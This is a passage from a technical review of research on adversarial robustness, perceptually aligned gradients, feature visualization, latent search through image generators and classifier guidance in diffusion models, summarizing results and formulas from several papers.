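However, these measurements are a weaker test than the theory requires. If a network's gradient points in a random direction, on-manifold and off-manifold changes of the same length affect its output equally, even though 96% of the gradient's squared length is off-manifold. A network can therefore look more robust to off-manifold changes in this test while most of its gradient is still off-manifold. The diffusion model is also an imperfect stand-in, because its gradient covers the whole image, including any background that the ideal classifier would ignore.

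In another experiment, Srinivas and colleagues tested the role of the background directly. They placed a letter "A" at random above or below each handwritten digit, then added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training widened the difference considerably.

### Training for readable gradients directly

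If robustness and readable gradients are two sides of the same property, training for readable gradients should also produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the network any attacked images. They added a term to the usual classification loss:

L = classification loss + λ Σ_c [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), t_c(x))].

Here ∇f_c(x) is the network's gradient for class c, and t_c(x) is a target direction that should make the image look more like that class. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The term depends on the gradient's direction but not its length, which matters because shrinking gradients is already known to increase robustness.

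Their simplest targets pointed from each training image towards one fixed photograph of the class, or towards the average of all its photographs. Their best targets came from a diffusion model, as the difference between its estimates with and without the class label:

t_c(x) = ∇log p(x|c) − ∇log p(x).

This estimates the Bayes-optimal gradient above, because the weighted sum in that formula equals ∇log p(x). The estimates were computed at a medium noise level because the two were almost identical at low noise and depended little on the particular image at high noise.

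On CIFAR-10, Ganz and colleagues got these results with a ResNet-18, using AutoAttack:

| Training | Normal images | Attacks up to 0.5 units of distance | Attacks up to 8/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one photograph | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
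| Adversarial, limiting total distance | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, limiting each pixel | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Aligned gradients therefore gave most of the robustness of adversarial training against attacks limited by distance, but much less against attacks limited per pixel. They also lowered accuracy on normal images more than adversarial training did. The method did better when data were scarce. On STL, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, the diffusion targets gave 65.96% accuracy under distance-limited attacks, compared with 46.33% for the better of the two adversarially trained networks. Adding the same term to existing adversarial training methods raised accuracy by one to two percentage points under the kind of attack they trained against, and by four to five points under the kind they did not.

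Increasing λ made the gradients more readable and the network more robust, which supports a link in this direction too. But training on even the weakest targets, such as gradients that always point towards the same photograph of a frog, raised accuracy under attack from zero to 47%, although a person would hardly make a given picture more frog-like that way. This complicates the interpretation, because some of the benefit may come simply from replacing an erratic gradient with one that varies smoothly from image to image.

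### How much of pixel space a class takes up

Srinivas and colleagues studied gradients at natural images. Salvatore and colleagues instead studied the set of all images, natural or not, that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for class c and define it as all x with pixel values between 0 and 1 and p(c|x) > 0.9.

They sampled the set with the pixel search from uniform noise described earlier, collecting up to a million samples per class.

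Strictly speaking, such a set always has as many dimensions as pixel space, because a tiny enough change in any direction leaves an image inside it. Salvatore and colleagues estimated an effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the set extends by a substantial amount. Their main measure was the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it is

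(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

When n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is n. They also estimated the dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the nearest, but in 20 dimensions it is only about 3.5% farther. In high dimensions this method needs an impractical number of samples, so it gives only a lower bound on the dimension.

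The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real photographs of a class. The nearest-neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. An ordinary ImageNet network, with the threshold lowered to 0.8, filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs.

CLIP gave a similar result. The set of images matching "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000 dimensions, and so did the set matching a string of random letters. All the sampled images looked like noise.

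The participation ratio partly reflects how the search begins. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its ratio is 3,072 before the search takes a step, and a search that finds the class nearby barely changes it. The earlier paper *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by starting from a photograph of another class and restricting the search to a random flat slice of pixel space. Two flat spaces with a and b dimensions generally meet only if a + b is at least 3,072. If slices of d dimensions are just large enough to reach a class, the class therefore has about 3,072 − d dimensions. For a well-trained network on CIFAR-10, every class had more than 3,000 dimensions by this estimate.

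Salvatore and colleagues argue that these huge sets are the reason adversarial examples exist. The more directions a set extends in, the closer it comes to any given image. They illustrate this with a randomly placed ellipsoid of d dimensions in a D-dimensional pixel space. The average squared distance to it from a random image is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. Each direction in which the ellipsoid does not extend adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In a simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

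If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have smaller perceptual manifolds that lie farther from random images. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The participation ratio, a measure of the manifold's dimension, fell as accuracy under attack rose, although none of the networks was trained to reduce it. Even the most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for photographs. The squared distance from random images rose from near zero for ordinary networks to about 600.

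Most samples from the robust networks still looked like noise, and only the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks produced recognizable pictures. In a network with 43% accuracy under attack, the participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and no class was recognizable. A network with 60% accuracy produced recognizable dogs and horses, with ratios of about 300. One with 71% produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

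However, a low dimension does not by itself make a network see as people do. Fort and colleagues found that training on randomly shuffled labels, which teaches a network nothing general, produced class regions of lower dimension than training on the real labels. Among the networks they compared for robustness to random noise and other image corruptions, those with higher-dimensional regions did better, which is the opposite of the pattern for adversarial robustness. These findings are compatible with those of Salvatore and colleagues, who suggest only that a low dimension is probably necessary for robustness to attacks. They did not test whether reducing the dimension would improve robustness.

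### Why the images from 2019 looked better

The noise from most of these robust networks seems to conflict with the recognizable images that Santurkar and colleagues made from a single robust classifier. On CIFAR-10, the two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Santurkar and colleagues | Salvatore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | Random draw with the average and covariances of the class's photographs | Uniform noise |
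| Kind of robustness | Changes limited by total distance | Changes limited per pixel |
| Limit on the search | 30 units from the start | Pixel range only |
| End of the search | After 60 steps | When the probability passes 0.9 |

The participation ratio depends only on covariances, so Santurkar and colleagues' starting images already had the same ratio as real photographs of the class, about 10. Salvatore and colleagues' starting images had a ratio of 3,072, and the search itself had to remove almost all of that variation.

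Robust networks have also produced recognizable content from noise, so the starting image can't be the whole explanation. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted random noise until a robust network's last internal layer responded as it did to a chosen photograph. The results resembled the photograph, even when it showed a kind of object that wasn't in the training data. Similar searches on ordinary networks usually produced an image that still looked like its starting point. Matching a whole layer guides the search much more than a class label does, but Engstrom and colleagues also got recognizable patterns from noise by maximizing a single number in that layer.

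The stopping rule probably matters as well. A search that ends as soon as the probability passes 0.9 leaves behind any noise it didn't need to remove, while one with a fixed number of steps keeps developing the image after the network is confident. Searching longer would not be enough for ordinary networks, since Nguyen and colleagues still got mostly unrecognizable images at 99.99% confidence. For robust networks, 0.9 is already high, because they typically give only 60% to 70% to photographs they classify correctly. Many of them are therefore more confident about these noisy samples than about real photographs.

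There is less evidence that the kind of robustness matters. The classifier that associated horses with blue sky was trained against changes limited per pixel, while Santurkar and colleagues succeeded on the same pictures with a classifier trained against changes limited by distance. But Salvatore and colleagues found recognizable horses and dogs using networks with per-pixel robustness, so this kind of training does not rule out good images.

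Among the 18 networks, the degree of robustness clearly matters, since only the most robust gave recognizable samples. This is compatible with the finding that excessive robustness makes gradients less readable. Networks in the excessive range suffer a collapse in accuracy, and the network with 71% accuracy under attack had not, because a network's accuracy on normal images is always at least as high as its accuracy under attack.

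Another difference is how far from photographs the search takes place. The theory of Srinivas and colleagues describes gradients at natural images, and uniform noise has no tangent space for a gradient to follow. A robust network can therefore have readable gradients at photographs and near starting images that resemble them, but meaningless gradients in static. The randomized smoothing experiments by Kaur and colleagues fit this explanation, because their network had learned to classify images far from clean photographs. Running the 18 networks again from class-based starting images, with the same stopping rule, would show how much of the remaining noise comes from the starting image and how much from the networks.

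## The view that the search is at fault: restricting the image by hand

A search on a robust network can end in a recognizable animal or in static, depending partly on where it starts and when it stops. Some researchers apply the same reasoning to ordinary networks. They argue that an ordinary network already contains the information needed to make a picture, and that searching over pixels leads to the wrong images.

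Photographs of bananas score highly for "banana", but so do a vast number of noise images, and the score does not steer gradient ascent toward the photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, add that a classifier is essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images it learned from. If so, its response to noise is little evidence of what it has learned, and a search should stay among images that look natural.

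Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) gave an early demonstration in *Inceptionism*, the Google post behind the "DeepDream" pictures. Starting from random noise and searching for an image the network would classify as a banana did not work well by itself, but it worked once they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. They concluded that networks trained to tell images apart contain quite a bit of the information needed to generate them.

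### Smoothness penalties and random shifts

This line of work is called feature visualization, because its usual aim is to show what a network, or one unit inside it, responds to. Mahendran and Vedaldi expressed the preference for natural images as two penalties. They maximized

C × s(x) − R_range(x) − R_TV(x),

where s is the score, C sets its weight, and R_range discourages extreme pixel values. R_TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

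R_TV(x) = sum over pixels of (h² + v²)^(β/2),

where h and v are the differences from the neighbours to the right and below.

The exponent β sets how heavily sharp changes are penalized relative to gradual ones. Suppose brightness rises by 1 across the edge of an object. A single sharp step adds 1 to the penalty whatever β is. Ten steps of 0.1 also add 1 in total when β = 1, but only 0.1 when β = 2. Setting β = 2 therefore favors gradual changes, which removes grain but blurs real edges. With β = 1, edges stayed sharper, but isolated spikes appeared in the images.

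Another technique, from Mordvintsev and colleagues, is to shift the image by a random number of pixels before each step. The linear scorer s = w·x shows why this helps. Averaging its score over many shifts is equivalent to blurring the weight pattern w by averaging its shifted copies. A checkerboard pattern changes sign when it moves by one pixel, so it cancels out. Deep networks aren't linear, but their gradients also contain checkerboards, partly because many layers sample only every second pixel or so. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that random shifts gave larger and crisper structures.

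As with randomized smoothing, one could equally say that the shifts repair the scorer.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, combined several of these transformations. At each of 2,560 steps, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. They also maximized a class's raw score instead of its probability, because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the other classes' scores.

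### Why a change of variables changes the result

Olah and colleagues also searched over Fourier components instead of pixels. They wrote the image as a sum of these wave patterns, which range from coarse to fine, and adjusted the strength of each one. Any image can be written this way, so the change excludes no images and leaves their scores the same, but the search produced much better pictures.

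To see how, write the image as x = Az, where z holds the new variables and A is an invertible matrix. If g is the gradient with respect to the pixels, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀg. A step of size η changes z by ηAᵀg, which changes the image by

Δx = η A Aᵀ g,

whereas pixel search would change it by ηg. Both steps raise the score, and both vanish only where g = 0, so the peaks are the same. Between the peaks, however, the two searches move in different directions and can climb different ones. In optimization this technique is called preconditioning.

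In natural images, the strength of a wave is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. Olah and colleagues scaled the variables to match, which multiplies a wave of frequency k by about 1/k. Each gradient step applies this factor twice, once through A and once through Aᵀ, so the wave's step is multiplied by about 1/k². For the same gradient, a wave with 50 cycles across the image therefore changes about 2,500 times less per step than a wave with one cycle.

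Suppose a score has two equally high peaks. A coarse change to the image reaches one, and a fine change of the same size reaches the other, but the slope towards the fine peak is three times as steep. Pixel search moves three times as far in the fine direction as in the coarse one and tends to end in noise. If the new variables scale the fine direction by 1/10, the search moves only 3/100 as far in the fine direction as in the coarse one, so it climbs towards the coarse peak instead.

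It is less clear that this happens in practice. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their variables led the search to a different peak or only delayed it from reaching the usual one. The score kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the search had not reached any peak. If the variables only cause a delay, the noise would return in a long enough search.

The method also works less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer, a more recent design than the networks Olah and colleagues used. The resulting images had far more energy in fine waves than natural images have. Unlike this method, their alternative, MACO, excludes some images from the search. It fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet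 photographs and lets the search change only the phases, which set the waves' positions.

Fel and colleagues then removed the random transformations from both methods, using another transformer. The raw score is the quantity that the search maximizes:

| Method | Raw score | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MACO, with random crops and added noise | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| MACO, with added noise only | 8.18 | 299.2 |
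| MACO, with neither | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| Fourier variables, with random transformations | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| Fourier variables, without them | 12.4 | 312.5 |

Within each method, less natural images scored higher. This is a problem for the view that the pixel search is at fault, because the search finds images that score better. The result is consistent with recognizable pictures being among the high-scoring images, but not with their scoring highest.

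### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, make the boldest recent case for the search view. They generate pictures from text using only CLIP as the scorer, with no trained generator. They write the image as

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) ).

Each P_r is a colour image of r by r pixels, where r runs from 1 to 224, and "resize" enlarges it to full size. P₁ sets one colour for the whole picture, and P₂₂₄ sets individual pixels. The tanh function limits the sum to between −1 and 1, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

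CLIP converts an image or a text into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The search maximizes

the average over i and j of cos( f_i(augment_j(I)), u_i ),

where f_i is the image half of CLIP model i, u_i is that model's embedding of the text, and augment_j is a random alteration. Each step works as follows:

1. Add up the components to form the image, on an enlarged canvas of 336 by 336 pixels.
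2. Make 32 copies, each a 224-by-224 window shifted by up to 56 pixels in each direction, with random noise of standard deviation 0.2 added.
3. Score the copies with three CLIP models.
4. Average the gradients and adjust all the components at once.

After 100 steps, which take seconds on one graphics processor, the central 224 by 224 pixels are the result.

P₂₂₄ alone could produce practically any image, so the sum excludes almost no images. If r takes every value from 1 to 224, the sum has about 11.3 million variables, or 75 for each pixel value. Like the Fourier variables, they change how fast the search moves in different directions. Suppose that enlarging P_r copies each value into a square block. The gradient for that value is then the sum of the gradients of the pixels in the block. If brightening any of the 50,176 pixels raises the score equally, P₁ moves the whole image 50,176 times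 as far as P₂₂₄ does. If neighbouring pixels have opposite gradients, as they do in static, the gradients cancel when summed and only the finest components change much. This calculation describes a single step, and Fort and Whitaker say that they lack a complete theory of why the method avoids adversarial images.

They show the effect of each part with three pictures. Optimizing pixels directly gave noise. Adding the random alterations and the three models gave some structure but no coherent scene. Then adding the components of different sizes gave a natural-looking picture. They report that neither the alterations nor the components are enough alone, but that one model is enough and using three helps only marginally.

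The main measurement is the frequency spectrum of the generated images, whose power falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency, as in natural images. This is weak evidence about CLIP, because optimizing over variables that favour coarse structure pushes the spectrum toward this shape with any scorer. It is also weak evidence of realism, because recognition depends mostly on phase, and an image with a natural spectrum and random phases shows no objects.

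The other claims rest on examples. Fort and Whitaker show 18 pictures from varied prompts, four runs each of a volcano and a winter scene in Cambridge, and several flags and edited photographs. They report no FID scores or ratings by independent viewers, and they acknowledge that quality varies between runs and prompts.

Fort and Whitaker also used the prompts to restrict the image by hand. They often gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight, because otherwise the caption tended to appear as text in the picture. Written words are easier to recognize than static, but they still let an image score highly with CLIP without depicting the subject.

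### How much comes from the prior

The obvious objection to all these methods is that the realism comes from the prior, not the network. Olah and colleagues raised it themselves. They arranged the methods by how much they restrict the image, from no restriction, which gives adversarial images, to choosing among real photographs. They warned that with a strong learned prior, it may be unclear which parts of a picture came from the network.

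The warning applies to *Traditional Classification Neural Networks are Good Generators* (Wang and Torr, 2022), which reports an FID of 6.88 on ImageNet, about the same as a leading GAN's 6.95 and far better than DeepDream's 134.69. However, the method passes the image through a second network, trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs, before it reaches the classifier. It also pushes the average and spread of the classifier's internal features towards those of real images of the class, and FID measures a similar match. The classifier can steer such a system, but these results don't establish that it supplied the realism.

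*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further and replaces the score. It searches for an image whose internal activations have the same distribution as those of real photographs of the class. CLIP correctly classified 66.6% of the images VITAL made from an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 12.9% for MACO, 6.7% for the Fourier method and 69.1% for real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, people's descriptions of VITAL's images also came closer to the true class. VITAL's images are the best of the group, but they no longer test what happens when someone maximizes a score.

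Other results show that the network does contribute. When Mordvintsev and colleagues searched for "dumbbell", the pictures included a weightlifter's arms, which no smoothness rule could have supplied, so the network had apparently learned that dumbbells come with arms. Fort and Whitaker also used the embedding of a photograph, instead of a text, as the target. The search recovered the photograph's main objects, colours and layout from 512 numbers, although their prior contained nothing about that photograph. Changing the model should hardly matter if the prior did everything, but they noticed that some CLIP models were particularly bad at generating pictures, for no obvious reason.

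*Deep Image Prior* (2017) helps to separate the classifier's contribution from the prior's. It describes a search for images that reproduce AlexNet's internal response to a photograph, once with a total variation penalty and once with the image written as the output of an untrained network. For the deeper layers, the penalty still gave noisy images, while the untrained network often gave interpretable ones. Neither prior had learned from photographs, so the content had to come from AlexNet, but its visibility depended on the prior.

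### Whether the pictures describe the network

If the content comes from the network, the pictures should help people predict how it responds to ordinary images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with the method of Olah and colleagues. Participants saw pictures made for one unit of a network, then chose which of two photographs activated that unit strongly. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they instead saw photographs that strongly activated the unit, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster.

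Reference pictures helped less in a harder test. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy activated the unit more. Participants were right 60% of the time with no reference pictures and about 67% of the time with either synthetic pictures or photographs. In a similar test by Fel and colleagues with 174 participants, pictures from MACO gave a significant benefit over having no pictures, but pictures from the 2017 method did not.

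Adversarially training the classifier helps even when the search already has these restrictions. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine networks using more than 130,000 responses. Synthetic pictures from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were substantially more helpful than those from an ordinary one, though still less helpful than photographs. Adversarial training and restricting the search therefore seem to address partly different problems.

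Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, argue that even a clear picture can mislead. Someone who knows a function's highest and lowest values, and the images that produce them, can guess the midpoint for every other image and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any rule there is a network with the same extremes on which the rule errs by at least that much. This worst-case result is compatible with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured.

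They also built such a case by adding a small detector to a classifier. The detector was 99.49% accurate at telling photographs from the images that arise in a search. The altered unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but during a search it passed on another unit's response, so the resulting picture showed something unrelated, in one version the Mona Lisa. The classifier's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

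Few people will encounter a network rigged in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified one. They compared its activations for pictures made with the 2017 method with its activations for photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of different classes. They became more similar only in the last third. The restrictions had removed the visible noise, but most of the network still processed the pictures quite differently from photographs.

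## Optimizing through a trained image generator

Smoothness penalties and changes of variables encode the few facts about natural images that researchers can write as formulas. A generator learns such facts from photographs. In latent search, the image is x = G(z), where G is the generator, and gradient ascent changes only the latent z, usually a list of a hundred to a few thousand numbers.

### How the generator filters the gradient

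Suppose the latent has k numbers and the image has d pixel values. The generator's Jacobian J is a table with d rows and k columns, and each column shows how all the pixels change when one latent number rises slightly. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the latent:

∇_z s = Jᵀg.

A step of size η along this gradient changes the image by approximately

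Δx ≈ η J Jᵀ g.

The Fourier variables in the previous section led to the same formula, with a matrix A in place of J. A was invertible, so it changed how fast the search moved in each direction but still let it move in every direction. J has far more rows than columns, so some directions are at right angles to all k of its columns. Multiplying g by Jᵀ removes the part of g that lies in those directions, so that part has no effect on the search.

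A simple generator might turn one latent number into two pixels of equal brightness, G(z) = (z, z). If the pixel gradient is (5, −3), pixel search brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. The latent gradient is the sum of the two, 5 − 3 = 2, so latent search brightens both equally. If the pixel gradient is (4, −4), a miniature checkerboard, the latent gradient is zero and latent search leaves the image unchanged.

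*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes multiplying the gradient by JJᵀ as an unnormalized projection onto the tangent space of the generator's images. The projection is unnormalized because JJᵀ also stretches the gradient, favouring the directions in which the latent changes the image most.

The linear scorer s = w·x shows how much the filter can remove. If w points in a random direction, its projection onto the tangent space keeps on average k/d of its squared length, where k is the number of latent numbers and d is the number of pixel values. With k = 100 and d = 150,528, that is about 0.07% of the squared length, or 2.6% of the length.

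In the earlier example, changing every pixel by 1/255 in the direction of its weight, a change with a straight-line length of about 1.5 units, raised the score by about 590m, where m is the average size of a weight. The best change of the same length that this generator can make raises the score by only about 15m. The standard deviation between images was 97m, so the gain drops from six standard deviations to about a sixth of one.

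With the generator, the search can still gain 590m, but it has to move about 59 units to do so, assuming the generator is roughly linear over that distance. This is nearly half the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures, so the search has to change the picture visibly to reach high scores.

### What the filter lets through

A visible change is not necessarily the right change. Let g* be the gradient of a score that always agreed with human judgment, and let e = g − g* be the scorer's error. The latent gradient is then

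Jᵀg = Jᵀg* + Jᵀe.

The filter removes the part of e perpendicular to the tangent space and keeps the rest. In the two-pixel example, a scorer that wrongly gives brighter images a higher "bathtub" score might have the gradient (1, 1), which lies in the tangent space, so the filter would leave it unchanged.

The robust classifier that associated horses with blue sky had a real error of this kind. A good generator of outdoor scenes can turn a sky blue, so latent search on that classifier could raise the "horse" score of a zebra image by changing the sky without changing the zebra. Classifiers learn such errors from photographs in which skies vary, so a generator trained on similar photographs can usually make the same changes. A learned error may therefore remain almost entirely, unlike the random error to which the 0.07% figure applies.

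The filter also weakens as the latent grows. With 4,096 latent numbers, a random gradient keeps 2.7% of its squared length, and with as many latent numbers as pixel values it could keep all of it. The calculation covers only small steps. Over a long search, the tangent space changes direction, and the generator's range may include adversarial images.

### How much of a real gradient survives

Peng and colleagues measured the filter on trained networks. They searched face generators for images that a face classifier would assign to a chosen person, and regularly computed

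|Pg| / |g|,

where P is the exact projection onto the generator's tangent space. This ratio is 1 if the gradient lies entirely along the generator's surface. For a random direction it is about √(k/d), which was 0.090 for a generator with 100 latent numbers making 64-by-64 images, and 0.058 for one with 512 making larger images.

The gradients of ordinary classifiers scored only slightly higher than random directions. Random directions had just 0.8% and 0.3% of their squared length along the generator's surface, so nearly all of each gradient pointed off the surface. The ratio stayed low throughout the search, even as the classifier's confidence rose steadily.

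The searches worked, although the pixel gradient was mostly noise even on realistic faces. The small amount of signal left in it was enough to find the right face. In one high-resolution experiment, a separate classifier recognized the intended person in 86% of the images. This is good evidence that restricting the search can be enough, but it also confirms that the scorer's gradient is poor.

Peng and colleagues then trained classifiers to have more of their gradient in the tangent space. They estimated that space at real photographs with the image decoder from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The shares below are the squares of their average ratios:

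| Approximate share of squared gradient in the tangent space | Accuracy on photographs | Searches that produced the intended person |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (ordinary training) | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| 6% | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| 11% | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| 16% | 91.80% | 69.72% |

A larger share helped a little until the loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit. Peng and colleagues ran the search only once per classifier, so these small gains may be partly due to chance. Averaging the gradient over 50 randomly cropped, flipped and rotated copies of the image had a clearer effect, increasing the share without retraining the classifier and raising the success rate from 86% to 91%. Random transformations had also improved pixel search, and this simpler technique is still useful with a generator. The gains were less consistent at low resolution.

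These ratios compare the gradient with the generator's surface, which is not the same as the set of natural images. A generator with 100 latent numbers cannot make every natural change to a face, so the part of the gradient it filters out may include some meaningful changes.

The success rates also depend on which classifier evaluates the images. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, warn that a generator may encode features that a network can use to identify a person but that mean nothing to people. They used two classifiers to evaluate the same images from latent search on an adversarially trained network. The ordinary classifier recognized the intended person in 43% of the images, and an adversarially trained one did so in 90%.

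### Early searches and the need for a prior on the latent

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, used latent search to visualize classifiers. Their generator had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the 4,096 numbers in a late layer of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. They searched for a latent z that maximized

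s(G(z)) − λ|z|, with λ = 0.005,

and clipped each latent number to the range from zero to three standard deviations, as measured on photographs. The clipping substantially improved the pictures, so the generator alone was not a sufficient restriction. They also found no correlation between how high a picture scored and how recognizable it was, and chose the search settings by looking at the results.

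An experiment with three new classifiers tested whether the content of the generated images came from the classifier or the generator. Each classifier was trained on 1,000 normal classes and 1,000 altered ones, in which the photographs had their quarters rearranged, their colour channels swapped or their details blurred. The generator stayed the same. Optimizing for a normal class often produced a coherent object in natural colours, while optimizing for an altered class produced cut-up, miscoloured or blurred objects.

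The classifier had therefore supplied much of the structure. The test also showed a weakness in the restriction, because a generator trained on natural photographs could produce scrambled images when those scored higher.

The pictures were best when the classifier had the same architecture as the network whose features served as the generator's latent. They were worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet, which are more accurate architectures.

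The method also tended to produce the same picture of a class from different starting points. In Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, the search becomes a way of drawing varied samples. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a latent given class c is proportional to p(z) × p(c|G(z)). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which leads to the update

z_new = z + ε₁ ∇log p(z) + ε₂ ∇log p(c|G(z)) + noise of standard deviation ε₃.

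The prior term moves the latent towards values typical of real images of any class. The classifier term moves it towards the chosen class, and the noise keeps the search from settling on a single picture. Applying the same rule to pixels, with ε₁ and ε₃ set to zero, gives ordinary pixel search. The earlier method had a classifier term but no noise, and its only prior term shrank the latent slightly towards zero at each step.

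With that simple prior, the search kept returning to one composition, such as a close-up of a single flower on a green background. These pictures resembled the few real photographs that scored highest for the class, and they showed little of the class's variety. Adding noise and a small network trained to directly model the 4,096 latent numbers let the search move more freely, but the pictures were no better or more varied.

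The version that worked generated an image from the latent, then used the original classifier's layers to convert the image back into a latent. This process tends to make an unrealistic latent more realistic, so the change in the latent serves as an estimate of ∇log p(z). The method produced varied and often nearly photographic images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Bayes' rule gives the prior and classifier terms equal weight. Nguyen and colleagues got better results with separate weights, and their best version used 10⁻⁵ for the prior (ε₁) and 1 for the classifier (ε₂). A larger ε₁ pulled the images towards generic pictures and away from the class.

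The same generator and prior were less reliable when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions. Many images matched the requested text, but others were unrecognizable even though their captions scored highly. The researchers suggest that the captioning network was easy to fool, and that gradients from the 10 to 15 words in a caption may have conflicted.

VQGAN-CLIP, which Katherine Crowson and others developed in 2021, used CLIP as the scorer instead. It searched the latent of VQGAN, a generator that builds an image from a grid of learned codes, until CLIP scored the image as a good match for a text. Fort and Whitaker later used CLIP without the generator.

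### Classifier guidance in diffusion models

A diffusion model turns pure noise into an image by repeatedly following its denoiser's estimate of ∇log p(x_t), the direction in which the noisy image x_t becomes more probable. To aim for class c, one can add a classifier's gradient:

∇log p(x_t|c) = ∇log p(x_t) + ∇log p(c|x_t).

These are again a prior term and a classifier term, and most samplers also add fresh noise at each step. Dhariwal and Nichol applied the idea to ImageNet in 2021 under the name classifier guidance. In the notation of Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, each step moves the average μ of the next, slightly cleaner image to

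μ′ = μ + γ Σ ∇log p(c|x_t),

where Σ is the variance of the noise added at that step and γ is the guidance scale.

Roughly, a guidance scale of γ raises the classifier's probability to the power γ. Suppose two images are equally likely under the diffusion model and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. At γ = 1, the sampler favours the higher-scoring image by 1.5 to 1, and at γ = 10 by about 58 to 1. A higher scale therefore gives more typical members of the class and less variety. This description is approximate because scales other than 1 do not generally correspond to a valid probability distribution, according to a proof cited in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022).

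Guidance differs from latent search in one important way. The classifier's gradient goes directly into the noisy image without passing through a generator's Jacobian, so the denoiser has to remove any meaningless part in later steps. (Optimizing the starting noise would be latent search in the strict sense.)

The classifier also has to work on noisy images, because the image is mostly noise for much of the process. Vaeth and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier trained to label faces as female or not, and its accuracy fell to chance before the images had gone through a quarter of the noising steps. The usual solution is to train a classifier on images at every noise level.

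With such a noise-trained classifier, Vaeth and colleagues found that raising the scale at first made the generated faces more like real photographs of the target class, as measured by FID. Beyond a scale of about 40, the resemblance declined because the classifier term outweighed the denoiser. FID against photographs of all faces rose throughout, which is partly expected when the images cover only one class.

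### Guidance with ordinary classifiers

When Vaeth and colleagues used the ordinary classifier in the same way, its gradients pushed the process so far off course that it produced no usable images. They then applied the classifier to the denoiser's estimate of the finished image:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) × estimated noise) / √α_t,

where α_t is the fraction of the noisy image's variance that comes from the original image. The gradient now passes back through the denoiser, which multiplies it by the denoiser's transposed Jacobian. This brings back a filter like the one in latent search, at a considerable cost in memory.

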